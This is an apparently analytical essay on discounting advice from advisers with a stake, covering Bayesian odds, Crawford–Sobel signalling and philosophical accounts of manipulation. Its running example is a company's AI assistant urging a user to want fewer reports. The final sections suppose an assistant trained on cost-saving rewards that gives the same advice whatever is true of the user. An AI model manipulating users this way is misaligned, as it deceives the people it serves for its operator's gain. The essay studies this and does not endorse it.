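A listener can use Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, to calculate how far to discount an interested adviser's word. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies the theorem to sources of differing reliability. The listener needs to know how likely the adviser would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false.

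Suppose the woman starts out thinking that wanting less is as likely to be right for her as wrong. Imagine 200 people in her position, 100 of whom would be better off wanting less. An independent adviser tells 80 of those 100 to want less, and mistakenly tells 20 of the others the same. The advice is right for 80 of the 100 people who hear it, so if she hears it, she should raise her belief that wanting less is right for her from 50 to 80 per cent.

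Suppose an adviser who gains when people want less gives that advice freely, to 95 of those for whom it is right and 70 of those for whom it is wrong. The advice is then right for 95 of the 165 people who hear it, or about 58 per cent. Suppose a provider who charges by use, and so loses money by the advice, gives it reluctantly, to 50 of those for whom it is right and only 5 of those for whom it is wrong. Someone who hears it from this provider should raise her confidence that it is right for her to 50 out of 55, or about 91 per cent.

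The last column of the table assumes that an adviser who doesn't say "want less" says "keep wanting twelve".

| Adviser | Says "want less" when it is right | Says it when it is wrong | Her belief in wanting less after hearing it | Her belief after "keep wanting twelve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Gains if she wants less | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Loses if she wants less | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

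An adviser with a conflict of interest is therefore worth listening to when he advises against his own interest. If the flat-fee company's assistant tells her to go on wanting twelve, that is better evidence for twelve than the same advice from the independent adviser.

The general rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the advice = odds before × (chance of the advice if right ÷ chance of it if wrong).

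The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for the independent adviser, about 1.36 for the one who gains and 10 for the one who loses. If the woman had thought beforehand that there was only a 20 per cent chance that wanting less was right, then by the same rule her estimate would rise to 50 per cent after advice from the independent adviser, 25 per cent after advice from the one who gains and 71 per cent after advice from the one who loses.

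A ratio above 1 means that the advice should still move her slightly in its favor. Someone who hears of the company's saving and concludes that wanting less must be wrong for her discounts the advice too much. That conclusion would make sense only if the assistant gave the advice more often to people for whom it was wrong than to people for whom it was right.

All these rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 70 per cent. If the assistant gave the advice to only 30 per cent of the people for whom it was wrong, hearing it would raise her confidence that it was right for her from 50 to 76 per cent. If it gave the advice to 90 per cent of them, her confidence would rise only to 51 per cent. The size of the company's stake doesn't settle which rate is more realistic, because if a large saving had no influence on the assistant's training or instructions, its advice may be as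 good as the counsellor's. Advice that goes against one of the adviser's interests doesn't always deserve the full 91 per cent either, because it may serve another. For example, a waiter who advises against an expensive starter may be hoping that the table will trust him about the wine.

Asking the same assistant again doesn't help much, since whatever inclined it towards the advice the first time will probably do so again. Five advisers who each had the 1.36 ratio and judged her case separately would together carry slightly more weight than the one independent adviser, but five conversations with the same assistant are not separate judgments.

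Hahn and colleagues show that a partly reliable source can move a listener's belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the assistant judges perfectly and says what it finds, and a 40 per cent chance that it tells everyone to want less and makes up whatever evidence suits. The woman is then certain to hear the advice if wanting less is right for her, and has a 40 per cent chance of hearing it if wanting less is wrong for her. The advice is therefore 2.5 times as likely in the first case as in the second. If she starts out 50 per cent confident that she should want less, the assistant's word alone can raise her confidence to at most 71 per cent, even if it reports a hundred studies. To go further she would have to look up some of the studies herself.

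A poor argument may even count against its conclusion. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that the speaker wants to persuade her. Such a speaker would use strong evidence if he had it, so when he offers weak evidence she can infer that he has nothing better. Suppose the assistant always argues for wanting less and always gives its best reason. It has a strong reason, such as a list of unopened reports, 80 per cent of the time when wanting less is right but only 10 per cent of the time when wanting less is wrong. If it tells the woman only that many people find contentment in simplicity, her belief that wanting less is right should fall from 50 to about 18 per cent. This inference works only if the assistant could have seen the list, because an assistant with no access to her account might have nothing better to offer even when it was right.

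People seem to reason roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students to judge short conversations in which, for example, one man told another that a drug was safe because experiments had found no side effects. The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and a report in the journal *Science* more convincing than a circular email. Strong evidence also made more difference when it came from the better source, as the theory predicts. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) found in three experiments that people's opinion of a personal attack varied with the probabilities that matter on a Bayesian account. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatai and Oaksford, 2015) likewise found people extremely sensitive to whether a fact about a speaker was relevant evidence. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian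 model best described how people weigh an adviser's motives.

People may still discount by the wrong amount or miss an incentive. In an experiment in Thaler's *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), incentives made senders of political messages less truthful, but receivers rated the senders as if nothing had changed.

The woman's decision should depend on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on her belief of 58 per cent. If wrongly giving up ten reports would hurt her twice as much as rightly giving them up would help, she should do it only if she is more than two-thirds sure. Of the two advisers, only the counsellor would make her that sure. If she can try two reports for a month and go back to twelve without penalty, a mistake would do much less harm, and the assistant's advice may be enough to justify the trial.

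### How much an interested adviser can tell her

The calculation so far treats the adviser's habits as fixed. But an adviser who knows that his listener discounts his advice may change what he says, and she may then change how much she discounts it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out where these adjustments settle in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

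Let t, a number between 0 and 1, be the right level of wanting for the woman. If 1 stands for twenty reports a month, then 0.6 stands for twelve. The adviser knows t, but as far as she knows, every value is equally likely. After hearing him she settles on a level y, and her loss is (y − t)², so large errors are much worse for her than small ones. The adviser would like her to settle a little lower, at t − b, and his loss is (y − t + b)². The conflict between them is measured by b, and both of them know b. He can tell her anything without penalty, and she can't check what he says.

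With b = 0.1, exact advice doesn't work. Suppose t is 0.6 and she believes whatever number he gives. He will say 0.5, because she will then choose 0.5, which is what he wants. But she knows his bias, so she will add 0.1 to whatever he says. He will foresee this and say 0.4, and so on.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose he tells her only whether t is below or above some cut-off c. If he says "below", her best choice is the middle of the range from 0 to c, which is c/2. If he says "above", it is the middle of the remaining range, (1 + c)/2. He will use the messages honestly only if he has no preference between them when t is exactly c. His ideal level is then c − b, and it must lie halfway between her two responses:

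c − b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + ¼, which gives c = ½ + 2b.

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the same derivation for an adviser who wants a higher level, where the cut-off is ½ − 2b instead.

With b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.7. If the adviser says "below 0.7", the woman chooses 0.35, or seven reports. If he says "above 0.7", she chooses 0.85, or seventeen. When t is exactly 0.7, he would like her to choose 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. When t is 0.65, his ideal is 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so he truthfully says "below". When t is 0.75, his ideal is 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so he truthfully says "above", although he would rather she wanted less than she should.

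"Below 0.7" covers more than twice as wide a range as "above 0.7". The adviser can give only vague advice in the direction of his interest, but he can be more precise when he advises against it. The Bayesian table has the same asymmetry, but there the advice against interest was stronger because it was rare.

With b = 0.1, he can't add a third message. The condition at each cut-off makes every range 4b wider than the one above it, so three ranges would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. Three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. With b = 0.05, for example, the cut-offs are at about 0.53 and 0.87. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem that each such game has a largest possible number of ranges and that any smaller number, down to one, is also possible. With one range, she ignores him, so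 it makes no difference what he says.

As b grows, the cut-off, ½ + 2b, rises and reaches 1 at b = 0.25. "Above" would then never be true and "below" would always be true, so neither answer would give her any information. With that much bias or more, she can only ignore him and choose 0.5. An adviser who would like her to want five fewer reports than she should therefore can't usefully tell her anything, even though they both agree that she should want more when t is higher.

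Short of that point, the advice helps her considerably. If she ignores it, her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. With two messages and b = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.031, a reduction of 63 per cent. She would do better still if she could commit in advance to accepting whatever number he named, because he would then name t − 0.1 and she would never lose more than 0.01. But if he named 0.5, she would know that 0.6 was right and would want to choose that instead, so he has no reason to trust a promise to accept his number.

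### Where real advice differs

The model applies only where the adviser's ideal level rises and falls with hers. A flat-fee company that cared only about computing costs would want her to run no tasks, whatever t was, and she could learn nothing from its assistant's advice. But the company has some reason to care about t, because she might cancel if the advice served her badly. How closely this aligns their interests depends on how easily she could recognize bad advice and whether the company would want to keep her.

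She also doesn't know b, because she can't tell how much the company saves and the assistant may not pursue the saving at all. Its advice might come from a habit it acquired in training, without any calculation about how she will respond. The division at 0.7 would then not describe anyone's behavior, and she would do better to estimate how often the assistant gives this advice to people like her.

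Often the adviser can prove part of what he says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose the adviser has a dated log of which reports she opened, and she knows he could show it to her. If the log supported wanting less, he would show it, so if he doesn't, she can infer that it probably doesn't support wanting less. Reasons she can check can therefore tell her a lot even when b is well above 0.25. Advisers who dislike lying, or who would be punished if caught, can also convey more than the model allows.

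The model covers only one conversation. A mechanic who expects to see the same customer for ten years has a reason not to invent repairs, because one discovered lie could cost him all her future business. He risks discovery because a second garage can inspect the old part and find nothing wrong with it. An assistant that advises the same woman every week faces less of this risk, because advice to want less seldom leaves anything for a second adviser to inspect.

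### Why her later satisfaction proves little

Suppose she takes the advice and says six months later that she is perfectly happy with two reports. The advice lowered her aspiration level to two, so she would probably say this as long as she got two usable reports, whether the other ten would have wasted her evenings or doubled her income.

Her saying that she is satisfied is only weak evidence that the advice was right. Suppose 90 per cent of people who lower their desires on good advice later report satisfaction, and 80 per cent of those who do so on bad advice. By Bayes' rule, her reporting satisfaction should then raise her belief that the advice was right from 58 per cent to about 60, while reporting dissatisfaction should lower it to about 40. Dissatisfaction is more informative because lowered desires make it unlikely.

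She also can't easily see what she has given up. Advice about how to get twelve reports is easy to test, because she can count them at the end of the month. If she takes advice to want only two, she never learns what the other ten would have contained. A labourer who took Paley's advice in 1792 and stayed where he was might have sincerely told his grandchildren that he had never wanted anything else. His contentment would have been an effect of the advice, and he had no other life to compare with his own.

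The company's figures have the same problem. If it surveys its subscribers and finds that those who cut down are happier, the survey will have missed anyone who cut down, regretted it and cancelled. An assistant trained on such results would learn that the advice works. This could mislead even a company that wanted to know whether it was helping people.

Her old standard isn't neutral either. If she had kept wanting twelve, she might still be dissatisfied in six months, but that wouldn't prove the assistant right, because by her own account she was always dissatisfied. Some regret over the missing ten wouldn't prove it wrong, because people often regret giving up things that did them no good.

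Better evidence would come from facts that don't depend on how she feels, since the advice could change her feelings. Before cutting down, she could write down what each of the twelve reports was for and who was expecting it. After a month, she could check whether she had missed a deadline, lost a client or paid someone else to do the work, and what she had done with the free evenings. If three clients had left because their reports never came, that would be a real loss even if she were content with two reports.

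## Deciding whether the advice is manipulative

A month later the woman may find that two reports suit her well and still feel that someone manipulated her into wanting them. Whether she is right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers define it in several competing ways. Most of these definitions concern what an adviser believes, intends or cares about, so one adviser can count as manipulative and another not, even if both have the same stake and use the same words.

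Suppose the company's help desk employs three people, each of whom earns a $5 bonus whenever a customer cuts down. The woman knows about the bonus because the company announces it on the help page. Each of the three tells her, "You would be happier wanting two." The advice is good, because she opens only two of her twelve reports and has no use for the rest.

The sincere adviser has checked which reports she opens and believes what he says. He would gladly show her the list and discuss his bonus. The indifferent adviser hasn't checked anything, says the same to every customer, and neither knows nor cares whether it is true. The lying adviser looked at another customer's account by mistake, so he thinks she needs all twelve reports and will be worse off with two.

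Her brother also advises her to cut down. He gains nothing if she does, but he thinks she works too late. On Saturday he tells her that her children will remember her choosing the reports over them, hoping she will feel much guiltier than he thinks she should. On Sunday he tells her about a colleague who cut down to two reports and has never been happier, but he leaves out that the colleague had just retired.

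### Hidden influence and hidden motives

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. On this account the sincere adviser doesn't manipulate the woman, because she can see what he is doing and why. The lying adviser does, since his words would have little effect if she knew he didn't believe them. The indifferent adviser probably does too, because she mistakes a stock phrase for a judgment about her. The brother's story about his colleague works only because he hid the retirement, but he doesn't hide his attempt to make her feel guilty, and she may recognize it at once and feel guilty anyway.

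Guilt trips are a problem for this account, because most people call them manipulative. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father who gets his daughter to cancel a holiday in Brazil by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. The daughter may understand what he is doing. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also argues that manipulation is sometimes overt. Werner (2024) reports in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Susser and colleagues answer that open influence is either persuasion, perhaps with bad reasons, or coercion. Neither label suits the brother, because he isn't threatening her and doesn't himself believe that so much guilt is reasonable.

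Other philosophers look for a hidden motive. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deceiving someone about one's intentions. Gregory Whitfield, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and allow him to deny them. The indifferent adviser and the lying adviser both pretend to be giving an honest opinion when they are only earning a bonus. The brother pretends to be passing on useful evidence when he tells the story about his colleague. The sincere adviser intends what he appears to intend.

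A hidden motive is different from a stake. The woman knows about the $5, but she doesn't know that it is the indifferent adviser's only reason for speaking.

The usual counterexample is a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since his motive is obvious. Whitfield answers that a manipulator needs only a plausible way to deny his intentions. That might cover the brother's guilt trip, since he could say he was only thinking of the children, but it doesn't cover the teenager, who doesn't want to deny anything.

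### Good reasons used badly

Many philosophers have said that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, objects that much harmless behavior bypasses reason, such as smiling at a clerk or dressing well for a job interview. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, objects that manipulators can rely entirely on good reasons.

In one of Gorin's examples of manipulation, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques has long believed that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, intending that Jacques will take his own life, and Jacques does. James does not impair Jacques's reasoning, although he arguably exploits a mistake Jacques had already made about what gives life meaning. Gorin therefore adds a case with no such mistake.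 A man gives someone honest, sensible advice for two months so that she will believe an enormous lie he is planning, but he has to leave the country before he can tell it. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her with every piece of advice.

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one. Gorin points out that a manipulator can therefore use good reasons too. Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The indifferent adviser fits this definition even though his advice is right, because he would have said the same to a woman who needed all twelve reports. The lying adviser and the brother also fit it.

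Similar definitions of manipulation lead to slightly different conclusions. Massimo Renzo says manipulators intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. If the woman cuts down out of guilt, the brother has got her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The indifferent adviser isn't trying to make her do either, so he is harder to accuse of manipulation. Jason Hanna's definition requires nonrational means that make someone's deliberation worse, which fits a guilt trip better than plain advice.

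Gorin also describes a doctor who persuades a patient to want less. The patient is ninety, has perhaps six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for a minor condition. The doctor thinks the treatment would be wasted on her and does not intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt or alienate her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides against it. The figure is accurate, and the doctor may be right about the treatment. Gorin still thinks the doctor manipulated her, because he chose the wording to make her give up something her own values gave her reason to want.

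An objection to all these definitions is that people have several kinds of reasons, and an adviser could be faithful to one kind while ignoring another. Two reports might make the woman happier, for example, while ten broken promises made her less reliable. One possible answer is to judge advisers by the reasons they claim to be giving. The three at the help desk talk about her happiness, so they would be judged by whether they care if she would be happier. This works less well for the brother, who talks about her children's memories when he is worried about her sleep.

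### Trickery and sincere belief

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. A manipulator can work on a person's beliefs, desires or emotions, and Noggle thinks each has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person fall short of these ideals as he, the manipulator, understands them.

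Noggle bases this on a comparison with lying. A man who says what he thinks is false is lying even if it is true. In the same way, the lying adviser manipulates the woman even though two reports would suit her. The sincere adviser doesn't manipulate her, and wouldn't even if he were wrong about what suits her. Noggle says the same about a sincere advertiser, though he wonders whether any exist.

The indifferent adviser is harder to classify. Noggle counts it as deception to assert anything one doesn't believe in order to make someone else believe it. The indifferent adviser has no belief about the woman's happiness, so he deceives her by that definition. But Noggle then says that deceivers try to make people believe what they themselves think is false, and the indifferent adviser doesn't think what he tells her is false. This gap is awkward because a bonus can easily lead someone to stop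 asking whether what he says is true.

Noggle's account covers the brother's guilt trip, despite Gorin's objection that it overlooks manipulation for a person's own good, where the manipulator believes he is steering her towards what she has good reason to do. The brother wants a good result, but he tries to get it by making her feel guiltier than he himself thinks she should, and Noggle's ideals apply to the guilt as well as the result. If he thought she deserved to feel that guilty, Noggle would call it counselling. Barnhill makes the same distinction. The father in her example really objects to the cost of the holiday, but he makes his daughter feel guilty about something else. If she had embezzled money and he made her feel guilty enough to return it, Barnhill would not call that manipulation.

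Barnhill adds that influence is manipulative only if it makes someone fall short of an ideal in a way that is typically against their self-interest, or is likely to be in the circumstances. She adds this condition because a strategist who appeals to a politician's excessive ambition makes him fall short of an ideal, but seems to her to be giving ordinary political advice. Manipulation can still have a good outcome. A nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine is manipulating him, even though he needs the medicine.

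Barnhill's condition matters here because an adviser can urge the woman to want less either by appealing to her interests, as in "You would be happier", or by pressing her to give them less weight, as the brother does with his guilt trip. The condition makes the guilt trip easier to call manipulative. Barnhill also treats simple lying as a separate kind of wrong, so on her account the lying adviser deceives the woman without manipulating her.

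Noggle judges manipulation by the adviser's own standards, which is a problem when self-interest has shaped those standards. Werner imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon. He deceives them and plays on their emotions, but he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them, so by Noggle's definition he never manipulates anyone. Few real advisers are like Egon, but a landlord who has repeatedly saved money by not replacing kitchens may sincerely believe that tenants are better off without new ones.

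Noggle accepts that sincere people can do serious wrong without manipulating anyone, and says that a sincere racist may be worse than one who is only pretending. Hanna would judge manipulation by whether the resulting belief or emotion is objectively faulty. By that standard, the landlord could be manipulating his tenants without knowing it. Noggle sees little point in forbidding people to do something they can't tell they are doing. Whichever view is right, the tenant can still complain that the landlord believed what suited him and never looked at her kitchen.

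### Pressure, carelessness and mistakes

Some manipulation involves no trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset her. She hasn't persuaded or forced him, but he finds it awkward to say no. They call this manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion. One sentence from a help desk puts no such pressure on the woman, so on this account none of the three employees manipulates her, including the liar. The brother's guilt trip does put pressure on her.

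An account of manipulation as pressure leaves out lying, so it can't cover every case. Most of its defenders agree, and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone. Joel Rudinow therefore defined manipulation as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases but doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk suggests that manipulators have a kind of carelessness in common. They don't choose their methods in order to show people reasons. His main test is whether the adviser would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed any reasons to the person. Someone trying to persuade would have done so, whereas a manipulator would have used whatever worked. Klenk compares this to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech without concern for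 the truth. On this view, a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, but only because those arguments win votes, is manipulating them.

The indifferent adviser is therefore clearly manipulative. The lying adviser and the brother also fail the test. The sincere adviser passes, but only because he wants the woman to see why two would be enough. Merely telling her "You would be happier wanting two" explains very little. If he were content for her to obey without understanding, he would be careless in Klenk's sense, even if he cared deeply about her happiness.

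Klenk allows advisers to have self-interested motives. Someone who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not care about everyone who walks past it. By the same reasoning, an adviser may want his $5 as long as he tries to earn it by showing the woman the reasons she has.

On this account, manipulation is very common. Parents manipulate small children whenever they get them dressed without explaining why, and lovers and friends do it constantly. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is wrong only where people ought to persuade each other. To show that manipulation was wrong, an accuser must therefore also show that persuasion was called for. The woman could probably do that, since she had come to the help desk for advice.

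In 2025 Noggle gave a different answer to the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now holds that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives people false beliefs or unsuitable emotions, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgment, which is also a mistake. The brother manipulates his sister by trickery if she feels too guilty, and by pressure if she gives in while still thinking that she should keep all twelve reports. The lying and indifferent advisers leave her with a true belief about the reports, but she wrongly thinks that they have judged her case and believe what they say. If that mistake counts, they manipulate her too.

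The account does not easily cover pressure that a person gives in to for sensible reasons. Suppose the brother telephones every evening until she decides that some peace is worth more to her than ten reports. She may be right, and he has still manipulated her. Noggle suggests that his account can also be put in terms of tracking reasons, which would help here because the wish for peace is a reason the brother created, and it has nothing to do with whether she needs the reports.

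### A matter of degree

Some philosophers have given up looking for a definition. Felicia Ackerman lists conditions connected with manipulation, none of them necessary or sufficient by itself. Barnhill's version of the list has sixteen items, including deviousness, pressure, leaving out information, ulterior motives and aiming to benefit the manipulator. This is the only one of these accounts in which an adviser's gain counts towards manipulation in its own right, and it is one of the sixteen items.

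Cohen also treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to varying degrees. He thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. The features include getting into her head, exploiting her weaknesses, hiding what one is doing, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The sincere adviser's influence has almost none of these features, the indifferent adviser's has some, and the liar's and the brother's have more.

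Cohen's view gives no clear answer about the cases in the middle, which are often the ones people argue about. In later work, Barnhill suggests a practical way to handle them, which is to identify the feature that provoked the accusation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. The woman could then complain that the indifferent adviser pretended to have an opinion, without first proving that this makes him a manipulator.

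The table shows whether each adviser manipulates the woman, assuming she knows about the bonus. The row on tracking reasons follows Gorin's definition, and the row on trickery follows Noggle's first account.

| Account | Sincere adviser | Indifferent adviser | Lying adviser | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Probably | Yes | Only with the half-truth |
| Hidden motive | No | Yes | Yes | Only clearly with the half-truth |
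| Failure to track reasons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No | Only with the guilt trip |
| Carelessness | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inducing mistakes | No | Yes, if misplaced trust counts | Yes, if misplaced trust counts | Yes |
| Cluster of features | Hardly | Somewhat | Largely | Largely |

Having a stake is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The sincere adviser has a stake but isn't a manipulator on any of these accounts. On every account, at least one of the brother's tactics is manipulative, even though he has no stake. A stake may still explain why an adviser became indifferent or decided to lie, and it may affect how wrong his conduct was.

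### What makes manipulation wrong

Renzo thinks manipulators use a person's ability to choose for their own ends. To earn his $5, the lying adviser needs the woman to think sensibly. She has to care about being happy, give some weight to an adviser's opinion and act on her conclusion. This explains why people resent manipulation even when they lose nothing by it, and why they resent it more when someone profits.

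The brother seems to escape this criticism because he is serving her ends and not his own. Renzo replies that the brother is still imposing an end on her, that she should reach the goal he has in mind, and isn't leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a harder case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be justified overall, but it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her. The brother has much less excuse, because nobody is in danger and he could have told his sister that he was worried about her.

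Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. Noggle similarly thinks friendship depends on an unspoken agreement not to manipulate each other, but he finds no such general agreement between strangers. On this view, the brother's guilt trip may be worse than the same words from a salesman, because she had reason to expect better from him.

An adviser's stake can also matter because of the terms on which people consult him. If the company describes its help desk as a service for finding out what customers need, an employee who thinks only about his bonus breaks those terms. If it calls the same employees its cost-reduction team, customers have less reason to expect impartial advice, though they could still object to a lie.

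Sophie Gibert, quoted in Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right. In one of her examples, a saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that he will pay more for a sweater. In another, a basketball player taunts an opponent into playing badly. Gibert thinks neither does anything wrong, though both make someone's reasoning worse. Parmer answers that the ethics of such tactics is much disputed, and that competitive activities may have conventions permitting what would otherwise be wrong.

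Gibert also discusses Molly, who wants to date Tom and knows that her friend Sue does too. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men. She hopes that Tom, who isn't tall, will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert's explanation is that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it too convenient to introduce that right just where the view needs it, without a general theory of such rights. He also doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people but allow manipulating them.

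Parmer's criticism is fair, and the brother's guilt trip strengthens it, because it is hard to name a right that the brother infringed. But Gibert's approach is useful when someone can name the right. The woman can say that the lying adviser violated her right not to be deceived, which is clearer and easier to defend than saying that he manipulated her.

### Saying nothing about the bonus

Until now the woman has known about the $5 bonus. Suppose instead that the company keeps it secret and she assumes the help desk has nothing to gain. The sincere adviser still believes, correctly, that two reports would suit her. He tells her so and doesn't mention the bonus.

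Because of her assumption, she trusts him more than she would an adviser she knew would gain. The sincere adviser may be as accurate as an independent one, but she cannot know that, and his silence has kept her from asking.

If he stayed silent so that she would trust him more, several of the accounts give reasons to call his advice manipulative. His influence depends partly on something he has hidden from her. His silence also resembles one of Noggle's examples of manipulation, in which a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. Noggle says that deliberately leaving out relevant information is manipulative even if every statement is true. Cohen's list of manipulative acts includes keeping someone in the dark. Even Gibert could object, since the woman presumably has the same right not to be misled as Tom.

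This seriously challenges the claim that having a stake isn't enough to make an adviser manipulative. The adviser is honest in what he says, well informed and correct, and he manipulates the woman merely by having a stake and not mentioning it. If people usually assume that advice is independent, almost any adviser with an undisclosed stake would be a manipulator.

The claim still holds, because the adviser manipulates her by exploiting her false assumption, and he could do that even if he gained nothing. Suppose a consultant belongs to a movement that preaches simple living. He gains nothing if she cuts down, but he lets her think that his advice comes from studying her business. He misleads her in the same way as the adviser with the bonus. A car salesman who doesn't mention his commission, however, may mislead nobody, because his customers expect him to earn one.

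An adviser may also stay silent about his bonus without meaning to mislead. If he has forgotten it, he isn't being manipulative on Noggle's account, because he didn't intend to leave anything out. If he never wonders whether customers know how the company pays him, he may be manipulative on Klenk's account, because he may not care whether they can assess what he tells them.

The difficult case is an adviser who remembers the bonus but thinks it irrelevant because he is sure it hasn't influenced him. Under Noggle's definition he isn't manipulating her, because the test is what the adviser himself considers relevant. That test is too lenient, because the bonus is relevant to how much she should trust him, however sure he is of himself. A fiduciary would have a legal duty to tell her about it. Other advisers may not, but an adviser who realizes she is relying on a mistaken belief that he is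 independent isn't being open with her if he keeps quiet.

The sincere adviser, then, avoids manipulating the woman only if she knows about his stake, or doesn't assume he has none, or he doesn't realize that she is making that mistake.

### When nobody knows what the adviser intended

The original remark came from an AI assistant, and it may not be possible to say whether the assistant believed it, disbelieved it or had any intention at all. Most of the accounts can't be applied without knowing this. Noggle defined manipulation by the manipulator's intention partly so that at least the manipulator could always tell whether it had happened, but with an AI system there may be nobody who can tell.

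People can apparently manipulate each other without a conscious plan. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend that. If Joan is manipulating them, the lack of a conscious plan wouldn't rule out manipulation by the assistant either. But Joan has feelings that explain her presents, and it is uncertain whether the assistant has anything comparable.

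The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a program that tries different versions of a web page and keeps the ones that make people do more of something, such as buying a product. The program might settle on methods that everyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could respond that it manipulates its users, because manipulation never requires an intention, or that it doesn't, because manipulation always requires one. Some philosophers say that such programs manipulate people only in a looser sense, or that their influence merely resembles manipulation.

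Suppose the company trains its assistant with rewards for saving computing power, and the assistant learns to say "You would be happier wanting two" because customers who read it run fewer tasks. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires an intention has to say that the assistant doesn't manipulate the woman. But she is in the same position as a customer of the indifferent adviser, because she reads what looks like a judgment about her, and the assistant would have written it whether or not it was true of her.

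Klenk's account handles this case better because its main test doesn't depend on the assistant's conscious intentions. The test is whether the assistant would have used a different method if this one had failed to show her any reasons. Klenk hopes that researchers can test such claims with causal models, though finding out what actually influenced an adviser is a separate task. Cohen's cluster also applies in part. A system can hide how it works, exploit people's weaknesses and affect them in ways they don't want, even if it intends none of this.

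The remark may also be unrelated to what the company saves, as may have been true when Claude told users to go to bed. If an assistant picked up the habit by accident, it could still be careless, but the company's stake would not explain it.

The people who built the system can also be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designers didn't take enough care to stop it from influencing people manipulatively. A company would have failed to take that care if it rewarded its assistant for reducing use and never checked whether the advice suited the people who received it. Its staff can find out what they rewarded and whether anyone checked, even if nobody learns what the assistant intended.

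## Testing whether the stake shaped the advice

Someone who hears advice to want less usually can't find out how the adviser arrived at it. She may see that the adviser gains from it and infer that the gain produced the advice. Two political theorists disagreed about a larger version of this inference, that rulers who benefit from their subjects' low expectations have caused them.

### Rulers and resigned subjects

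In *Power* (1974), Steven Lukes criticized political scientists who looked for power only where people were in conflict. He thought a ruler also exercises power by shaping what people want, and suggested that the supreme exercise of power may be "to get another or others to have the desires you want them to have". People whose desires suit the ruler don't complain, so someone looking for conflict will find none and may wrongly conclude that everyone agrees.

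Jon Elster replied in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, whose title chapter starts from La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them too green. Elster calls the fox's new attitude an adaptive preference, because it has adjusted to what he can get. Nobody persuaded the fox to change his mind, and subjects who see no prospect of a better life may likewise lower their hopes without any help from their rulers.

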